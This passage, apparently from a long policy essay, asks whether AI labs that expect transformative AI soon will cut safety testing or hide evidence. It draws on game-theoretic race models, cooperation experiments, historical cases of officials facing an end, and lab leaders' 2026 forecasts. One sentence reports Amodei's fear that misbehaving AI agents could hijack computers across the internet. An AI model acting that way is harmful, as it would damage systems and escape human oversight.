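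In a second version of the model, which may suit labs better, each player suspects that the other may prefer to cooperate as long as its partner does too. A lab's leaders might have this preference about testing if they fear a disaster but do not want to lose customers by being careful alone. The players can then cooperate until near the end, but they can also both cheat from the start. If only one player's motives are in doubt, both cheat throughout.

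Players may also be unsure how long the game will last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Rival labs are far from having common knowledge of when their race will end, so the strict argument that a known last round rules out cooperation does not apply to them. The rising chance that transformative AI will arrive is a more realistic threat to their promises.

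### What players do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by paying people to play. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó separated the effect of an uncertain ending from the effect of a longer game. He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, the students knew the number of rounds in advance. He compared games of equal expected length, so a game with a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, which lasts four rounds on average, was matched with a game of exactly four rounds. No two students played each other in more than one game.

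After the students had played three games of each kind, 46 per cent cooperated in the first round when the ending was random, and 35 per cent when it was fixed. By the fourth round, 35 per cent cooperated in the random games and 11 per cent in the fixed ones. Students who knew they were in the last round cooperated about as rarely as students who met only once. Over all rounds of the random games, cooperation also rose with the chance of another round, from 9 per cent when there was no chance to 38 per cent when the chance was three in four.

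Dal Bó also tested the threshold. He used two games in which the threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), was 0.54 and 0.45, and let both continue with a probability of 0.5, so cooperation could last only in the second. Both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds in the second game and 3 per cent in the first. The students responded to the threshold, but even above it pairs failed to cooperate in most rounds.

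Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same in a larger dataset, which combined 15 papers and covered 2,415 players and more than 157,000 choices. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round in games above the threshold, against 14 per cent in games below it. In some games well above the threshold, most players still cheated. Players were especially reluctant to cooperate when they stood to lose a lot if the other player cheated, so the trust figures in the table above may matter more than the threshold.

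These results are harder to apply to labs because players had to learn to respond to the horizon. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the effect of raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent. In the first game, it increased cooperation by only about 13 percentage points. By the seventh game the effect was 39 points, and by the fifteenth it was 61. Lab leaders have advisers and far more at stake than a student with twenty dollars, but they will go through the race to transformative AI only once, so a beginner's weak response to the horizon may be the better guide to their behaviour.

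A known ending reduces cooperation less than backward induction predicts. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, each against a randomly chosen partner. Some students played four-round games and others played eight-round games. The reward for cheating was small in the "easy" games and large in the "difficult" ones. In the easy eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose with experience, from 80 per cent in the first fifteen games to 88 per cent in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 per cent. In the difficult four-round games, first-round cooperation fell from 29 to 20 per cent.

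Most of the students learned to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat after it. In the easy eight-round games, cooperation unravelled from the end, but very slowly. Among pairs that began by cooperating, the most common round for the first breach moved one round earlier with every ten games. When Embrey and colleagues simulated a thousand such games, first-round cooperation remained above 80 per cent. In simulations with the other game lengths and payoffs, it soon fell below 10 per cent.

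Embrey and colleagues also asked why people cooperate more in longer games. A common explanation is that reasoning backward through many rounds is hard. They set the payoffs so that cooperating took as much trust in an eight-round game as in a four-round game, and students cooperated about equally often at the start of both. A longer game seems to help mainly because players have more to gain from cooperating. If labs behave similarly, a shorter race will weaken their promises, but higher profits from mutual restraint could make up for it.

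Two other experiments support parts of this account. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players were mostly right, and they expected cooperation to develop differently when the game had a fixed end. If labs followed this pattern, they would keep their promises for most of the race and break them shortly before the expected end, when their models would be most capable and testing would matter most.

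### Models of an AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the first of a series of mathematical models of a race for AI supremacy. This model adds a finishing line, which the prisoner's dilemma lacks. None of the models in the series uses observations of real labs.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic version of the race. In every round, two developers each choose between safe and unsafe development. The safe option costs c and moves the developer forward one step, while the unsafe option costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The two share the market's profit b in each round in proportion to their speed. After W rounds on average, one of them reaches the goal and wins a prize B, which they split if they arrive together. A developer that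 always chose the unsafe option has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything. Successful strategies spread because other developers imitate them.

When W is small, the prize is worth far more per round than ordinary profits. In one example, W is 100 and the prize is 10,000, so the prize is worth 100 a round, compared with a market profit of 4. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, safe development prevails on its own. If it is below 33 per cent, both developers are better off taking the risk. Between those levels, both would be better off if both developed safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

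*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) compares races of 100 rounds with races of a million. Spread over a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round and hardly affects the developers' choices. Han and colleagues intended their simplified payoffs for short races, but applying them to a million rounds gives a rough idea of the difference. If each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, the range of risks over which private and common interests conflict shrinks to about 50 to 64 per cent.

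Ordinary retaliation also fails when the race is short. Han and colleagues added developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, but the outcome was no safer. An unsafe developer always reaches the prize before a safe one, and retaliation cannot take the prize back. The calculations for the two labs had to exclude this case, in which a breach wins the race.

In these models, a race is "short" if the prize is large relative to ordinary profits, however many years the race lasts. Doubling the prize has much the same effect as halving the number of rounds. The models therefore support the view that labs can become careless when the end of the race is near, but because the prize outweighs later accountability, not because labs give that accountability less weight.

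Sanctions can work if they slow the cheating developer before it reaches the goal. In the 2020 model, a safe developer can punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher. If the sanction is severe enough to halt both, and the prize is large, safe development prevails throughout the range of conflict. But the same sanction discourages risk-taking when the danger is low and faster development would benefit everyone.

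*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a sanction that applies only to developers that break a promise. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cheats faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside institution, while one that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment. Developers willing to commit don't act safely unless their rival also commits, so rivals cannot exploit them by staying out of the agreement. Han and colleagues found that such commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short-race scenarios they considered. The sanction takes effect in the next round, rather than years later as a fine might, so the result depends on the other side noticing a breach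 that quickly and on someone having the power to slow the lab down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the effect of slower detection in a different model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm therefore has a selfish reason to slow down deliberately, or "pace". When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, and the threat of permanent racing if one firm stops pacing can keep both firms pacing.

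They then suppose that a firm can hide a new model from its rival until it deploys it. A longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before the rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length. If the danger is high enough, pacing can hold however long the delay is, because the firms fear the disaster itself as well as retaliation.

The model has no arrival date for transformative AI, but one can treat a short timeline as a higher discount rate, as in the formula for delayed penalties. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher discount rate favours racing if the danger grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety research, because less patient firms give less weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race. If the danger does not depend on how far ahead capabilities are, the discount rate does not affect whether racing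 or pacing is an equilibrium, so a short timeline does not undermine restraint in that version of the model.

Firms may also need to see each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm notices only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In one equilibrium, each firm keeps racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so both race forever.

People playing an AI race game respond to what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The maximum risk of a setback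 was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that players would choose the unsafe option less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but players did not.

In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who fell behind tended to take more risks. Rivals' conduct seems to have mattered more than the size of a penalty that came only at the end. But all the players faced the same uncertain ending, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have taken more risks in a shorter race.

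## What officials, rulers and managers did when they expected an end

The players in these experiments had a few dollars at stake, and nobody could punish them once the game was over. Officials and managers who expected their regime, company or term of office to end had far more to lose, and their behavior depended largely on what they thought would come next. Soviet officials in 1990 had little reason to fear punishment, while German officials in 1945 expected the Allies to put them on trial. A Brazilian mayor in a final term knew they could not be reelected but could still be prosecuted. These studies do not cover AI labs, so any lesson for labs is an inference.

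### No judge expected

In the late 1980s, Soviet officials and factory managers began to take for themselves the buildings, money and enterprises they managed for the state. Solnick's *Stealing the State* (1998) compares this to a bank run. Depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and the bank fails even if it would have survived had everyone waited.

*The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (Solnick, 1996) explains how such a run can start inside a government. Under Soviet central planning, it was unclear who owned assets, but local officials controlled them from day to day. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms gave these officials more autonomy, and so more opportunities to take what they controlled. When some did so and Moscow did not react, the others learned that their organisation might not last. Anyone who stayed loyal then risked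 ending up with neither a career nor a share of the assets. More officials took assets, and Moscow's authority weakened further.

Loyalty can collapse suddenly, as an invented example shows. Suppose an official's career is worth 60 if the organisation survives and nothing if it doesn't, and the assets within reach are worth 100. If the organisation survives, it catches four in five thieves and recovers everything they took. If it collapses, thieves keep what they took. When the official sees a 90 per cent chance of survival, loyalty is worth 54 and theft 28. At 60 per cent, loyalty is worth 36 and theft 52. Theft becomes the better choice below about 71 per cent, so a few unpunished thefts can be enough to turn everyone from loyalty to theft.

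The Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth organisation, broke up in this way. In 1987 it began to let local branches manage their own money, starting with 56 large ones and then extending this to the whole organisation. By 1989 its different levels had almost completely separate finances. The central leadership then moved its own funds into banks and companies to protect them. The Komsomol's head, Viktor Mironenko, told Solnick in March 1991 that branches in republics that broke away could not claim a share of these investments. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian branches had already closed or left.

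China gave its local officials even more autonomy in the same period, and its government did not collapse even though its economy was also changing quickly. Solnick argues that this was because Beijing could still monitor officials and had kept its reputation for punishing them. New forms of mixed ownership also made stealing state assets less attractive. The comparison suggests that officials take advantage of major economic change when they see enforcement failing, and that the change alone is not enough. But it covers only two countries, and the Soviet reforms increased what officials could gain from theft while also reducing the risk of punishment. The Soviet case therefore can't show how much of the theft came from discounting future penalties.

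Large numbers of American savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", which took deposits and financed mortgages, became insolvent in the 1980s. Economists usually blamed "gambling for resurrection", in which owners of failing thrifts made risky bets to try to recover, because the government insured the deposits and would bear much of the loss if the bets failed. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue that many owners had stopped hoping for a profit and were deliberately driving their thrifts into bankruptcy.

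They compare what a thrift is really worth, V, with the most its owner can take out of it, M. If M is less than V, the owner does best by running the thrift well. If M is greater, the owner does best by borrowing enough to take out M and leaving the government with the debt. Once the owner has chosen to do this, a dollar of future earnings is worth nothing to them, because it would go to the creditors.

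Suppose a well-run thrift is worth $10 million. If it makes reckless loans at high interest rates, its books show large profits for a year and regulators allow a dividend of $15 million. But the loans will later go bad, and even before the dividend is paid, the thrift's debts exceed the true value of its assets by $90 million. The dividend raises that shortfall to $105 million, which the government has to cover. The owner makes the reckless loans anyway, because they bring in $5 million more for the owner than honest management would.

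Akerlof and Romer write that many thrifts ignored basic rules of lending. Some did not even have borrowers fill in loan applications. An owner gambling on those loans would have wanted to know whether the borrowers could repay. In 1988, a company called Southmark gave its own thrift a group of businesses in exchange for real estate. An investment bank had valued the businesses at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the deal. By 1990 it was clear that the businesses were worth less than nothing.

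M could exceed V because accounting rules were loose, regulation was weak and owners thought they ran little risk of prosecution. Some misjudged that risk, since prosecutors later convicted hundreds of thrift executives and their associates. People's behavior before an expected end depends on the penalties they foresee, which may differ greatly from those they later face.

### A judge expected

In October 1943 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union announced that Germans responsible for atrocities would stand trial in the countries where they had committed them. They also warned Germans who had not yet taken part to stay out, but the killing continued. Between May and July 1944, German and Hungarian officials deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz.

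As defeat came closer, some senior Germans tried to win favor with the Allies. In the spring of 1945 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, let the Swedish Red Cross take thousands of prisoners out of concentration camps, and he met a representative of the World Jewish Congress to discuss releasing more. Karl Wolff, an SS general, secretly negotiated the surrender of the German forces in Italy, which took effect a few days before Germany's own. Wolff escaped trial at Nuremberg, but a West German court convicted him in 1964 for his part in deporting Jews to the Treblinka death camp.

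The same people also hid what they had done. The SS blew up the crematoria at Auschwitz, burned records and marched prisoners away from the advancing armies, and many thousands died on the way. Expecting a trial gave Himmler a reason both to free some prisoners and to destroy the evidence about others. The releases came very late and went mainly to people whose freedom the Allies would notice.

The East German secret police, the Stasi, mostly destroyed evidence. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, its officers began shredding files, and when the machines broke down they tore up paper by hand. Citizens occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt on 4 December and its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. They saved most of the files, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper. Stasi officers had faced no penalty for spying on citizens until the regime ended.

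British colonial administrations also destroyed or removed files before they handed over power. In 1961 the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, told them not to leave their successors any papers that might embarrass the British government or expose its informers. Officials burned some files, sank others at sea and sent the rest to Britain. Fifty years later, Kenyans whom colonial forces had abused in detention camps sued the British government, which then admitted that it still held thousands of these files. In 2013 the government agreed to pay more than 5,000 claimants £19.9 million of public money, and the officials who had run the camps paid nothing.

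At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, a penalty fifty years away keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight, so it should hardly have mattered to anyone in 1961. Officials still had reason to burn files, because burning them took very little effort and protected Britain from embarrassment and its informers from revenge in the months after independence.

Concealment may be so common among people who expect to be judged because it costs little. Suppose a lab values the expected penalties from a future judgment at $20 million. Proper testing would cost $50 million and prevent the judgment. Deleting internal messages would cost $1 million and halve the plaintiffs' chance of winning, saving the lab $10 million in expected penalties. The lab therefore deletes the messages and does not test. If somebody else held copies, deleting the messages would achieve nothing, but the lab still would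 not test unless it valued the expected penalties at more than $50 million. Preserving evidence and making penalties large enough to prompt testing are therefore separate tasks.

### Rulers who fight on

People who expect severe punishment may also try to prevent the end. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans asked why governments that are losing a war often refuse to settle. After a moderate defeat, democratic leaders usually lose office but keep their freedom, and highly repressive dictators can often stay in power. Leaders in between, who exclude most people from power but cannot fully suppress them, risk prison, exile or death even if they lose only moderately. They have little to gain from limiting their losses, so they keep fighting in the hope of a victory that would save them. Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders did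 not reduce their demands as their prospects worsened.

Such rulers used to be able to escape into exile. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii and Idi Amin of Uganda to Saudi Arabia. Until 1998, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders did. Since then they have been about six times less likely than other leaders to do so, according to Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes.

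A ruler might value keeping power at 0, safe exile at −20, and prison or death at −100. If the ruler sees a 20 per cent chance of winning the war, and losing means prison or death, fighting on has an expected value of −80, so the ruler leaves. If exile has an 80 per cent chance of ending in prison, its expected value falls to −84, and the ruler fights.

Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* treats Pinochet's arrest in 1998 as a shock that changed other leaders' expectations but was unrelated to their own wars. Krcmaric compares leaders who had committed atrocities with leaders who had not, so a change that made exile less attractive to everyone cannot explain the difference between them. Other changes after 1998 that affected only the first group still could. Exile also remains possible for some leaders accused of atrocities. Krcmaric named Bashar al-Assad of Syria as a ruler who preferred to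 cling to power, but in December 2024 Assad fled to Russia, where he is unlikely to face arrest.

The threat of prosecution can also prevent atrocities, because leaders who want to keep exile open as an option have a reason not to commit them. Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs wars. According to a 2021 review in The Foreign Service Journal, the book tests this with statistics and the decisions of three rulers, Charles Taylor of Liberia, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso. The threat can deter leaders who learn of it before they have committed a crime, but those who learn of it afterwards have a reason to hold on to power.

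Similarly, a lab that expected ruinous penalties for something it had already done would have a reason to make transformative AI arrive sooner if it thought that would cancel the penalties. This motive is weak for an ordinary lawsuit. If a $1 billion judgment were due in four years but would vanish when transformative AI arrived, moving the median arrival date from three years away to two would reduce the judgment's expected cost by about $100 million. That is little compared with the other gains a lab would expect from getting there a year earlier. The motive could be much stronger for an executive who feared prison.

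### A fixed end of office

Term limits provide better evidence than collapsing regimes, because researchers can compare many officials who do the same job under the same laws. Since 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two terms in a row but not three, so only first-term mayors can seek immediate re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than those who could not.

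In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how it had spent federal money. In the 2009 working-paper version of their study, Ferraz and Finan used the reports on 496 municipalities to measure corruption. They counted spending as corrupt if the procurement was rigged, the price was above the market price or there was no proof that anyone had received the goods. By this measure, corruption affected 7.4 per cent of the audited money under second-term mayors and about 5.4 per cent under first-term mayors.

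Their model explains why a corrupt first-term mayor might hold back. Let r be what the mayor could steal now. Stealing it would cost the mayor re-election. A second term is worth δ(μ + E), where μ is the average amount the mayor could steal in that term, E is the satisfaction of holding office, and δ is the weight the mayor gives to the future. The mayor behaves honestly if

r ≤ δ(μ + E)

In this model, a corrupt mayor steals whatever is available in the last term because there is no next term to lose. The chance to steal later is part of what keeps a corrupt mayor honest in the first term.

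Second-term mayors could also be more corrupt because they are more skilled politicians, as winning twice suggests, or because they have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan tested these explanations by changing which mayors they compared.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | How much less corruption under first-term mayors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All mayors | – | 2.0 |
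| Same state and same audit lottery, with similar mayors and towns | Observable differences between places and people | 2.7 |
| Towns where the previous mayor narrowly won or narrowly lost re-election | Hidden differences between towns | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Only first-term mayors who later won re-election | Political skill | 4.0 |
| Only first-term mayors who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.9 |

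The gap remained in every comparison, although the estimates from close elections are imprecise. Ferraz and Finan also found no sign that first-term mayors had bribed the auditors for better reports. Second-term mayors who went on to run for higher office in 2006 were 4.9 points less corrupt than those who did not. The prospect of another election may explain this difference, but mayors with bad audits may also have decided not to run. Some second-term mayors could hope to return after sitting out a term, so the effect of a truly final term may be larger than the measured one.

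The gap was small in municipalities with a public prosecutor. It was 1.4 points in those with a local radio station or newspaper, and almost 10 points in those with neither. Ferraz and Finan suggest that better-informed voters remove corrupt mayors before they reach a second term, and that prosecutors make corruption riskier in either term. Prosecutors can charge mayors after they leave office, so mayors who can't run again still risk punishment.

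More recent evidence makes the effect look less reliable. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor. The share of money involved and the number of corrupt acts showed no statistically significant difference. Dahis and colleagues confirmed Ferraz and Finan's result for the years the earlier study covered, but found that the effect was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015.

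One likely reason is that the risk of prosecution changed. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to be prosecuted within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. When the risk was higher, mayors in both terms had reason to fear prosecution, and the horizon effect disappeared. Dahis and colleagues also found some evidence that first-term mayors from the fast-growing Workers' Party were unusually corrupt in the middle years, which would have narrowed the gap. They did not establish how much each explanation contributed.

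In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, Besley and Case (1995) argued that a governor who cannot run again should behave like someone who discounts the future more heavily. They compared American governors who faced a binding term limit with those who could run again, using data from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending changed when the limit was binding, but only under Democrats. Nationally, both were higher under governors who could not run again.

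The result changed when Besley and Case extended their data to 1997. Spending was still about $15 per person higher on average (in 1982 dollars) under governors who could not run again, but taxes were no longer higher. These governors taxed and spent more than others early in the period, but less by the end. Besley and Case could not explain the reversal.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, think that earlier work mixed up two kinds of governor who could not run again, those in their only permitted term and those who had already won re-election. In the 1950s, most were in their only permitted term. Many states later allowed a second term, so more of them had already been re-elected. Voters had removed some of the weaker governors at re-election, and those who remained had more experience.

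To separate these effects, Alt and colleagues compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower, under those who could. The researchers then compared first-term and second-term governors with the same right to run again, and the second-term governors did better. The two effects were about equally large, so the skill of re-elected governors could hide the effect of having no further election. Comparisons between labs could mislead in the same way, because a lab whose leaders expect transformative AI soon might also have better engineers or more money, and so test its models more carefully than its timeline alone would suggest.

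Officials who will not face another election do not always behave worse. Alt and colleagues describe several studies of members of Congress who were about to retire. Some found that they voted less often, and others that they voted more closely in line with their own convictions. If lab leaders stopped caring about later accountability, their personal values would also matter more, and those values might favour caution.

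### What carries over to labs

None of these studies measured the carry-over κ, the share of a penalty's force that remains after the end, so the values below are rough estimates of what people seem to have expected.

| Who expected an end | What they expected afterwards | What they did | Suggested κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet officials | No superior strong enough to punish them | Took the assets they managed | Near 0 |
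| Thrift owners who looted | Losses for the government and little risk of prosecution | Drove their own firms into bankruptcy | Near 0 |
| German officials, 1944–45 | Trial by the Allies | Freed some prisoners and destroyed evidence | Far above 1, since the old regime did not punish these crimes |
| Stasi officers | Exposure, and perhaps prosecution | Destroyed files | Far above 1, for the same reason |
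| British colonial officials | Embarrassment for Britain and danger for informers | Burned or removed files | Above 0 for the government, near 0 for most individuals |
| Rulers responsible for atrocities | Safe exile before 1998; possible arrest abroad since | Often left before 1998; more often stayed and fought since | Low before 1998, higher since |
| Brazilian mayors in a final term | No election next time, but possible prosecution | Stole more, mainly where prosecution was unlikely | 0 for votes, near 1 for prosecution |
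| US governors in a final term | No election next time | Taxed and spent more in the early decades | 0 for votes |

The mayors provide the strongest evidence that a horizon effect exists, but they also show that it can be moderate even when one penalty is removed. In the original data, the share of audited money misused was about 37 per cent higher among second-term mayors than among first-term mayors, and in later years the difference disappeared. Other penalties, and perhaps the mayors' own honesty, restrained most of them.

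Unlike a mayor in a final term, who leaves office while the voters and courts remain, lab leaders expect to stay in charge of their companies while the institutions around them change. That makes them more like the Soviet officials, whose positions could outlast the state that supervised them. But those officials could see the state failing, because their colleagues were taking assets and nobody stopped them. A lab that defied a court today would face judges, police and banks that mostly do not expect the current order to end. Labs would probably need to see other companies ignore the law without consequences before they behaved like the Soviet officials.

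Labs also hope to gain power from transformative AI. A lab that expects to become more powerful than the courts has a reason to set κ near 0. But the hope of a large gain can also make a lab more careful, because a lab that misbehaves might lose that gain. In Ferraz and Finan's model, a mayor refrains from stealing when a second term is worth more than what the mayor could steal now. The prospect of transformative AI gives labs a similar reason for restraint if customers, regulators or partners can exclude a careless lab from the race, but a reason to hurry if the fastest lab wins whatever its conduct.

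Labs are also less certain about when the end will come. A mayor knows when the term will end, and thrift owners could choose when to default, but a lab has only a forecast. If a lab offended its regulators and customers in 2026 because it expected transformative AI in 2028, and the technology arrived in 2040, it would have to deal with them for twelve years longer than it had expected. This uncertainty should make labs more cautious than mayors, unless their leaders are very confident in their forecasts.

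Until transformative AI arrives, labs also need capital from private investors and work from engineers who can find other jobs, and both groups can punish a lab within months. By contrast, a mayor in a final term receives federal money whatever the voters think, and the government's guarantee kept deposits flowing into insolvent thrifts. Akerlof and Romer note that private lenders who can be exploited in this way soon stop lending or demand protection. The threat of losing staff or capital restrains a lab only if investors and engineers object to careless conduct. If they also expect transformative AI soon, or mainly want the lab to win, they may press it harder to hurry than to test. A lab that expected a government rescue because the country depended on its models would have less to fear from either group, and would be more like a thrift.

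Akerlof and Romer found the worst abuses at thrifts where one person or parent company was the owner and controlled the managers. Where ownership was spread widely, managers who wanted to keep their jobs and reputations did not loot, even though the owners could have profited. A horizon effect would therefore be most likely in a lab where a few people who expect transformative AI soon could overrule colleagues who expect to need their reputations for decades.

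Whether a lab hides evidence can help show which of these situations it thinks it is in. The Stasi shredded its files because it expected someone to read them and judge it. A lab that believed no court would ever reach it would have little reason to hide anything from one. Deleting messages that could be used against the lab in a trial years away would be bad conduct, but it would suggest that the lab still gave some weight to the verdict. The evidence would be weak if the same messages could also embarrass the lab next week.

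## What lab leaders say they expect, and whether they act on it

As of December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they expect AI to match people at all kinds of mental work before the end of 2029. OpenAI's leaders say something similar is close but give no date. These forecasts give the leaders less reason to worry about later penalties only if they believe the forecasts and also expect courts, money or public opinion to lose force when the technology arrives.

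### What they predict

| Who | Said in | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if more computing power keeps improving AI |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
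| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | December 2026 | The "singularity", when AI advances too fast for people to understand or control | No date, but humanity is on its "eve" |
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | September 2026 | AI that increasingly drives its own development | The next few years, if AI continues on its current path |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
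| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | No date, but it is "in sight" |

Between April and October 2026, Hassabis moved the far end of his AGI forecast from about 2031 to 2029. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. By October he was saying two to three, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for deciding whether a system counts as AGI, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

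In June Hassabis said AI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, with a century of change in a decade. That would count as transformative, but a decade is long compared with a lawsuit. If AGI arrived in spring 2029, a judgment due in December 2030 would come less than two years into that decade.

Amodei's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive has hardly changed this year. In January, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought this might be his most explicit forecast yet. Because businesses take time to adopt new technology, Amodei expected AI to displace only half of entry-level white-collar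 jobs within five years. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the remaining wait was "a year or two". In September, Amodei (2026) feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could hijack computers across the whole internet within six to twelve months.

OpenAI's leaders are vaguer about the world and more exact about their own products. On the podcast where Altman made his remark about the singularity, he also said that it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly future models would achieve things (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on *An Alien Mind*, wrote that Pachocki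 expects recursive self-improvement in a few years, but Pachocki said only that the pace "could" last that long.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself two targets, according to the news site The Decoder: an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had built the intern, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Meeting the first target on time makes the second more credible, although it was OpenAI itself that judged the first target met.

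Musk's forecasts have slipped. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and at Davos in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year or 2027. If he always believes such AI is one or two years away, he could give less weight to later penalties indefinitely.

Labs disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they define it differently, so leaders who disagree could both be right about the same technology. Curi and colleagues reported that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and that its leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival when they released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A month later, Hassabis still thought AGI was two to three years away, but his definition requires every cognitive ability of the human mind.

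People at Anthropic disagree more about how dangerous transformative AI will be than about when it will arrive. The researcher Jacob Coxon left in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices, companies and governments could make the risks "very small".

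All these dates are predictions of when AI will have certain capabilities. None of the six leaders in the table said by when courts would stop enforcing judgments or money would stop buying things, which is the date the formula for delayed penalties uses.

### Paying people to reveal their beliefs

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that God would take believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Many listeners to his station, Family Radio, said they were certain of it. Shortly before the date, the economists Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha, Ernesto Dal Bó and Justin Rao tested whether they meant it, and published the results in *The Economics of Faith* (2016).

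The economists offered Camping's followers a series of choices between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Because the later payment would come after 21 May, anyone who expected to be in heaven by then should take the $5, however large the alternative.

But people also take small sums early because they are impatient, or because they doubt a stranger will come back and pay. The economists therefore made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also believe Christ will return but do not set a date. Only Camping's followers, then, had a religious reason to treat 21 May as a deadline.

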